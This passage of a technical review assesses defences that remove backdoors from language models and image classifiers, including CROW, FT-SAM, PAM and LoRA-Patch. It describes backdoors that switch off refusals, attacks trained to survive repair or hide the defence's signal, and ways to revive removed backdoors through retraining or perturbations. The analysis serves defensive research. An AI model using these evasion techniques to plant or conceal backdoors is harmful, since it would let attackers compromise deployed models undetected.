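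### Poor tuning and unsuitable repair data

Huo and colleagues report CROW's weakest results. They studied LoRA adapters, which people download to specialise a trusted model. They trained adapters to solve school mathematics problems and planted backdoors that make the model answer harmful requests, using the same five types of trigger as CROW's original tests.

Each cell in the table gives the average ASR, then accuracy on the mathematics problems, in per cent.

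| Model | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CROW | LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8 / 72.3 | 78.4 / 69.4 | 74.6 / 69.6 | 39.0 / 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 / 70.6 | 72.7 / 69.5 | 71.7 / 70.4 | 40.2 / 69.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2 / 59.7 | 78.6 / 58.9 | 78.6 / 56.7 | 50.1 / 57.4 |

The individual ASRs match whole numbers out of 99 prompts, so each answer counts for about one percentage point. On Llama-3-8B, CROW's average improvement amounts to 11 fewer harmful answers out of 495, which could easily be chance. When the researchers trained adapters on common-sense questions instead, CROW made a similarly small difference, lowering the average ASR from 73.5% to 72.9%.

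Since the triggers were familiar, the behaviour they activate seems a more likely cause of the failure. The original tests of CROW mostly used backdoors that produce insults, refuse harmless requests or insert a line of code. The repair data, a few ordinary instructions with good answers, directly contradicts these behaviours, but it doesn't contradict a backdoor that switches off refusals because it contains no harmful requests. *BackdoorLLM* also found that CROW did little against backdoors of this kind.

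Zhang and colleagues' tests fit this explanation. They ran CROW on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and the conventional backdoor's ASR fell to 7.2%. But the refusals may have caused most of this drop, since ordinary safety training removed the same backdoor completely. Running CROW on these examples with and without its consistency loss would show how much smoothing contributed.

CROW's settings may also have been too weak for the adapters. Huo and colleagues used the default smoothing weight of 5.5, although CROW's inventors had needed 11 for backdoors that cause refusals. For LoRA-Patch, they measured one backdoor's ASR at different strengths and chose a strength that worked well, which a defender without the trigger couldn't do. The comparison therefore favored LoRA-Patch, though tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which was more than 28 points on every model.

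LoRA-Patch can also lower this ASR more directly, because it compares the adapted model with the trusted base model and pushes the hidden representations towards the direction associated with refusing. This should increase refusals of harmful requests whether or not they contain a trigger. The researchers report no ASR baseline for harmful requests without the trigger, so part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more harmful requests overall rather than from a weaker backdoor.

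A low learning rate, which limits how far each training step moves the weights, may explain another failure. Zhang and colleagues gave CROW a learning rate of 0.00005 on Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.0000003 on Qwen3.5-9B, following the settings for BEEAR. On Qwen, CROW lowered the conventional backdoor's ASR only from 99.0% to 76.4%, while ordinary safety training lowered it to 1.4%. The low rate did not prevent all change, since CROW lowered another attack's ASR on Qwen from 96.2% to 1.0%. But that model had also answered 97% of harmful requests without a trigger, so it hardly counts as having a backdoor.

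The conflicting results for FT-SAM against BadNets on traffic signs suggest that its performance also depends on the setup. A method that can give either result isn't reliable enough for a defender who can't measure the ASR.

### What the repair costs

The MMLU scores from Das and colleagues suggest that CROW can do considerable damage. The questions have four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of about 0.25, and the original model's 0.46 is only 0.21 above that. The models with SFT backdoors averaged 0.18 above guessing before CROW and 0.07 above it afterwards (a score of 0.32), a loss of about three-fifths of their measurable knowledge. The VPI models lost less, falling from 0.46 to 0.40, but their backdoors remained.

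The larger Llama-2-13B lost accuracy too. The original model scored 0.52. With the repair, accuracy fell from 0.52 to an average of 0.44 for the CBA models, and from 0.49 to an average of 0.42 for the SFT models.

Without a comparison with clean fine-tuning, one can't tell how much of this damage comes from the consistency loss, because any training on 100 examples may cause some forgetting. But in CROW's original experiments, the repaired models were less helpful than those that received only clean fine-tuning, so smoothing probably contributed. In a later paper on detecting backdoors at runtime, Min and colleagues, who include three of CROW's four inventors, list "frequent output incoherence" among CROW's limitations.

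CROW did less damage in the adapter tests, where it reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 0.2 to 3.0 points. Those adapters specialise in a single task, and a narrow test may not detect a loss of general knowledge.

CROW also changed some opinions that it should have left alone. Das and colleagues tried to plant backdoors that make the model more positive about a topic, but these mostly failed because the model's answers were already positive. CROW raised the negativity score of one such model, trained with DPO on abortion, from 0.15, which was almost normal, to 0.36. The researchers call this over-correction, but the model had no strong positive bias to correct, so it may be simpler to see the change as an unpredictable side effect of retraining.

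### Attackers who anticipate a repair

Zhang and colleagues designed their new attack to survive later safety training. Roughly, it makes the model's early response to a triggered request resemble its response to the same request without the trigger. The attacker does not need to know which defence will follow. The table shows the attack's ASR before and after CROW, in per cent.

| Model | No defence | CROW |
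|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.6 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.4 | 89.4 |

The low learning rate may again partly explain the result on Qwen. It can't explain the result on Llama-3.1-8B, because the same settings had almost removed a conventional backdoor from that model. The attack also leaves the model useful and hard to distinguish from a clean one. The attacked Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 48.3% for the original model, and only 1.4% of harmful requests without the trigger succeeded.

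Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the trigger changes the model's prediction of the first word of its answer. With older backdoors, the difference was large in the later layers and shrank when a defence succeeded. With the new attack, it was close to that of a clean model from the beginning. A backdoor can therefore be highly effective without causing a large difference at the start of the answer. The researchers caution that this difference is only correlated with successful removal. They also did not measure change from one layer to the next, which CROW penalises.

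Stronger repairs did remove the new backdoor, but they also made the model less accurate. Seven passes of safety training, instead of three, lowered the ASR to 4.3% and MMLU-Pro accuracy to 38.1%. Pruning half of the weights lowered the ASR to 0.9% and accuracy to 21.8%. The researchers did not try CROW with a larger smoothing weight, so their test shows only that CROW at its usual strength fails against this attack. It remains unknown whether stronger smoothing could remove the backdoor without too large a loss of accuracy.

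An attacker who knows that a defender will use CROW could go further and train the backdoor to keep the consistency loss low on triggered inputs. The new attack was not trained this way, so it doesn't show that smoothing would fail against such an attacker, but tests of other defences make that failure plausible. Training against a runtime detector from CROW's inventors helped attackers evade it, and Huo and colleagues ran a similar test on LoRA-Patch. When the attacker trained the adapter to hide the signal that the defence uses, the average relative reduction in ASR fell from 56% to 22%, too little for a defender to depend on.

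Even a simple backdoor might evade a consistency loss, because small changes in directions that ordinary prompts rarely use barely raise the loss. A backdoor confined to such a direction might still not survive CROW, because the perturbations and the training on clean answers could disrupt it.

For image classifiers, an attacker could prepare for defences that flatten the loss surface by planting a backdoor where the surface is already flat, leaving the defence little to correct. Results from ordinary attacks suggest that this may not be enough. The LF attack had a very flat loss surface in *BackdoorBench*, yet FT-SAM still worked against it. If FT-SAM works mainly by shrinking large weights, as its inventors' measurements suggest, a flat surface would give the attacker limited protection. However, the LF attack was not designed to resist FT-SAM, and an attacker preparing for FT-SAM could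 also try to keep the weights small.

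## Tests of the repaired model: returning backdoors and hidden damage

An ASR near zero shows that a repaired model no longer gives the attacker's output on the triggered test inputs, but not how close it still is to doing so. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers whose backdoors five repair methods had apparently removed and trained them briefly on 1,000 images, at most ten of which carried the trigger. This training raised the average ASR from 3% to 87% in models repaired with FT-SAM, the method that flattens the loss surface. (Rui Min is not the Min who led the work on CROW.) Clean accuracy can also mislead, because the average can stay the same while a model gets wrong some inputs it used to get right.

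### Retraining on a few poisoned images

The main test used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 poisoned images among the 50,000. After each repair, the researchers trained the network for five more epochs on 1,000 images. The number of these that carried the trigger depended on the attack: one for Blended, two for LC (a clean-label attack), five for BadNets and ten for SSBA. They kept the numbers this low because even a network without a backdoor can learn one from such images. Ten BadNets images, for example, would have significantly raised that network's attack success rate (ASR).

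Besides FT-SAM, the researchers tested ANP, which prunes neurons; I-BAU, which trains on deliberately perturbed images; FST, which pushes the final layer's weights away from their backdoored values; and BTI, which reconstructs the trigger and trains on images that contain it. For comparison, they retrained a network that had never had a backdoor. They also tried "exact purification", which fine-tunes on correctly labeled images that contain the real trigger and so requires knowledge that a defender lacks.

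The table gives the average ASR over the four attacks, in per cent. PAM is the researchers' own remedy.

| Repair | After repair | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None (no backdoor) | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| BTI | 1.5 | 92.1 |
| PAM | 2.2 | 4.6 |

The same 1,000 images barely affected the clean network, so some part of the backdoor must have survived in the other five. The ASR measured straight after repair did not reveal this. The network repaired with FST had the lowest ASR, equal to the clean network's, and still relearned the backdoor almost completely.

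Of the five methods tested, only FT-SAM directly targets smoothness, and it smooths only the loss surface. I-BAU, which did worst, comes closer to smoothing across inputs because it trains the network to withstand perturbations. The test did not include CLP or CROW.

Repaired models often relearn the backdoor, but not always. On two other architectures, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, FT-SAM's average ASR after retraining was about 57%, and for LC it was only 18% and 12%. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the data, ANP kept the Blended backdoor's ASR at 0.8%.

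Anyone who can retrain a model can also plant a new backdoor in it by using more poisoned images, so this test mainly measures what a repair has left behind. But an owner who repairs a model and later fine-tunes it on public data does risk bringing the backdoor back, because that data may contain poisoned images. For the Blended attack, one poisoned image among 1,000 was enough to do this.

### Distance from the backdoored weights

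Min, Qin and colleagues think that most repairs stop too soon, at weights that are still close to the backdoored ones. To examine this, they mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired network, W₁:

(1 − t)W₀ + tW₁.

The mixture is the backdoored network at t = 0 and the repaired network at t = 1. For the ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored network's share exceeded about 80%.

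An invented example with one weight shows why the distance a repair moves the weights could matter. Suppose the backdoored weight is 0 and the backdoor works whenever the weight is below 1. One repair moves the weight to 2 and another moves it to 5, so both give an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. If retraining then moves the weight back by 1.5, the first network ends at 0.5 and the backdoor works again, while the second ends at 3.5 and the backdoor still doesn't work.

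Real repairs move millions of weights in different directions, so the mixing share isn't a distance that one can compare directly between methods. The researchers' remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), provides better evidence. It trains on clean images and on BTI's reconstructed triggers with correct labels, and minimises

L(W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖).

Each step computes the loss at a point a distance ρ back towards the backdoored weights. The network has to give correct answers at that point too, which pushes the solution further from the backdoored weights. For the Blended attack, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the ASR after retraining from 33.3% to 0.3%, but it also lowered accuracy after the repair from 94.0% to 92.0%.

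PAM is closely related to FT-SAM, which computes the loss at the nearby point where it is highest, so the researchers also tested FT-SAM's sharpness-aware training with BTI's reconstructed triggers. This combination repaired Blended poorly, leaving its ASR at 42.5%, but lowered the ASR of the other three attacks to between 3.7% and 7.8%. After retraining, even those three backdoors returned, and the average ASR across all four attacks was 96.5%. It seems that keeping the loss low in the direction of the backdoored weights protects a network from relearning a backdoor, while flattening the loss in whatever direction is steepest does not.

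PAM's results are good but less uniform than the paper's text suggests. Min, Qin and colleagues write that the average ASR after retraining stayed below 4.5% on all three datasets, but it was 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet in their results, and the repair also lowered accuracy there from 73.1% to 68.2%. On CIFAR-10 they used a ρ of 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender wouldn't know which attack to expect. They suggest choosing ρ to keep accuracy above a set threshold, which a defender can check.

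*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) later applied PAM and other repairs to vision transformers, a newer type of image network. PAM remained effective against BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware but not against Refool, SIG and Narcissus. The other existing methods failed. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, had an average ASR of 12.5% after retraining, close to the 10.0% of an idealised form of unlearning, so the test itself may account for much of the remaining ASR.

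### Reactivation without retraining

An attacker may be able to revive a backdoor without changing the deployed weights. Min, Qin and colleagues trained a small network to produce a perturbation for each image that changes every pixel value by at most 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range. The perturbation makes the repaired network respond to a triggered image as its retrained version would. The perturbations raised the ASR by an average of 66 points across the five repair methods. They had little effect on images without the trigger, or on networks that never had a backdoor.

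This is close to a direct test of smoothness across inputs, and the repaired networks mostly failed it. However, the perturbations are small at each pixel but not necessarily over the whole image. On CIFAR-10, changes of 6% can add up to a length of 3.5, which is more than that of the 3×3 white patch discussed with the certificates.

To produce the perturbations, the attacker must retrain the repaired network, which requires a copy of its weights. An attacker without the weights could instead use a network repaired by another method. Perturbations made this way worked less well, with an average ASR of 32%.

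### Traces in models that use language

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, looked for traces of backdoors in the weights of models that read both images and text. They compared how backdoored and clean fine-tuning change the weights. Most of the main directions of change were nearly the same, but one direction from backdoored fine-tuning was almost at right angles to the clean ones. Removing it from the weight change lowered the ASR to 0%.

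They then measured how much of this direction other repairs leave behind. If ΔW and ΔW′ are a layer's weight changes before and after the repair, and D contains the suspicious directions, the measure is

r = Σ‖ΔW′ᵀD‖² / Σ‖ΔWᵀD‖²,

with both sums over the layers. For example, a repair that reduces the component along D from 2 to 1.9 has an r of 0.90, and one that reduces it to 0.8 has an r of 0.16. For clean fine-tuning, fine-pruning, ANP and CLP, r was at least 0.93. For the researchers' own method it was at most 0.17.

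So CLP, the only smoothing method among them, left this trace almost intact. That doesn't prove the backdoor would return. A model that kept only the suspicious directions had a low ASR, so the backdoor also depends on the rest of the weight change, and a repair could disable it there. Yang and colleagues also had to adapt CLP from image classifiers, and they propose a competing method.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with a two-step repair for agents built on language models. The defender trains in a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to displace the unknown one, and then removes the harmless one. The first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest. The experiments also indicate that detecting a trigger and carrying out the attacker's behaviour are separable. The ASR measures only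 the behaviour, so a model with an ASR of zero may still detect the trigger, and later training could link that detection to the behaviour again.

These results don't show how quickly a backdoor would return after CROW. Researchers could find out by retraining three copies of Llama-2 on a few poisoned examples: one repaired by CROW, one repaired by clean fine-tuning, and one that never had a backdoor.

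### What a repair does to a clean model

Papers usually measure the damage from a repair as the drop in the backdoored model's clean accuracy. That drop mixes the effect of removing a backdoor with the effect the repair would have on any model. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) separate the two by training a twin network with the same recipe, schedule and random seed, but without the poison. They apply the same repair to both networks and call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container.

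Xu and colleagues used BackdoorBench, which doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins had up to ten poisoned images in their training data. They included a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. Using no poisoned images changed the tare by at most 0.35 points. The table shows the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, for a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 over 11 seeds. NAD trains the network to imitate the attention patterns of a fine-tuned copy.

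| Repair | Backdoored network | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

SAU and I-BAU, the two methods here that train on perturbed images, hurt the clean network more than the backdoored one. This matters to someone who repairs a downloaded model, which may be clean, as a precaution. If there is a 10% chance that the model has this backdoor, the expected loss is about 2.6 points with SAU (0.9 × 2.70 + 0.1 × 1.39) and 0.2 points with clean fine-tuning.

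The estimated accuracy loss from removing the backdoor depends on the starting point. The twin began at 93.71% and the backdoored network about 2.06 points lower. Fine-tuning took them to 93.58% and 90.64%, respectively. The backdoored network therefore lost 0.88 points more than the twin during fine-tuning but ended 2.94 points below it. Xu and colleagues report both figures and don't claim that either is the loss caused by removal.

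They also found that some repairs seem not to reduce accuracy because they finish the network's training. For three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), training ends before the learning rate falls, so the networks have unusually low accuracy before repair. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised the accuracy of the WaNet twin by an average of 1.84 points. After the researchers corrected the schedule, the same repairs lowered it by 0.78 points. When they gave BadNets the faulty schedule, a loss of 0.50 points became a gain of 2.08.

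FT-SAM showed the same reversal, from a gain of 2.14 points to a loss of 1.09. An increase in accuracy after flattening is therefore evidence that flattening is harmless only if the network was fully trained beforehand. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two used the undertrained networks to support a claim that the defence does not reduce accuracy.

The loss also depends on the amount of clean data. A model without a backdoor lost 3.79 points after fine-pruning with 1% of the training data and 0.28 points with all of it, so losses from papers that used different amounts of data aren't comparable.

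Xu and colleagues also tried the design on a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with continued fine-tuning and fine-pruning as the repairs. Repair lowered the backdoored model's MMLU score by 11.5 points and the twin's by about 10. They call this check exploratory because nobody would deploy a model with the repair settings they used. A twin would be especially useful for CROW, whose tests don't show how much it degrades a model without a backdoor.

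### Average accuracy and individual answers

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right both before and after a repair. Its accuracy stays at 90%, but the repair may have turned 50 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones, changing a tenth of its answers. With the same accuracy figures, the number of such changes could be anywhere from 0 to 200.

The changes can also fall mostly on one kind of input. If the test has ten classes of 100 images each, and all 50 new errors are in a class where the model used to get 95 right, accuracy on that class falls to 45%. Improvements in the other nine classes offset this loss in the overall accuracy.

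Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured such losses by class. For each class c, the preservation loss is

D_c = max(0, accuracy before − accuracy after),

so an improvement in one class can't cancel a loss in another. They report the largest D_c and the average over the worst fifth of the classes. Their main tests covered three attacks, six repairs and three image datasets. They first picked the version of each repair with the best overall accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%, and only then looked at the classes.

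On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a repair called D3 reduced the attack success rate of an Input-Aware backdoor to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, but one class lost about 25 points. In a network with a BadNets backdoor, ANP lowered overall accuracy by only 1.9 points, but accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52 points. In 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was never the one that lost the most accuracy. For example, I-BAU raised overall accuracy on traffic signs by 0.7 points after an Input-Aware attack, while a class other than the target lost 25 points.

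Smaller losses in the worst class are weaker evidence that the repair harmed that class in particular, because the largest of 100 noisy differences will be sizeable even if the repair affects all classes equally. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. If a repair randomly made an average of five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right in each class, the worst class would typically lose about eight points. (This estimate is not from the paper.) The nine-point loss after clean fine-tuning of a WaNet network is therefore consistent with chance, but losses of 25 and 52 points are far too large to be chance.

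Song and colleagues didn't test FT-SAM, CLP or any other method that smooths in the senses used here, so it is unknown how large this problem is for smoothing. Their measure can also miss changes within a class. If each of the ten classes in the invented example loses five right answers and gains five others, every D_c is zero, although 100 answers have changed. Finding such changes requires comparing the model's answers to each input before and after the repair.

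This comparison is harder for a chat model because the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A fair test would run each question through the unrepaired model several times, measure how much answer quality varies, and count a drop after repair as damage only if it exceeds that variation. CROW's MT-Bench scores are lower than those after clean fine-tuning, but they are averages over many questions, so they can't show whether the repair made most answers slightly worse or a few much worse.
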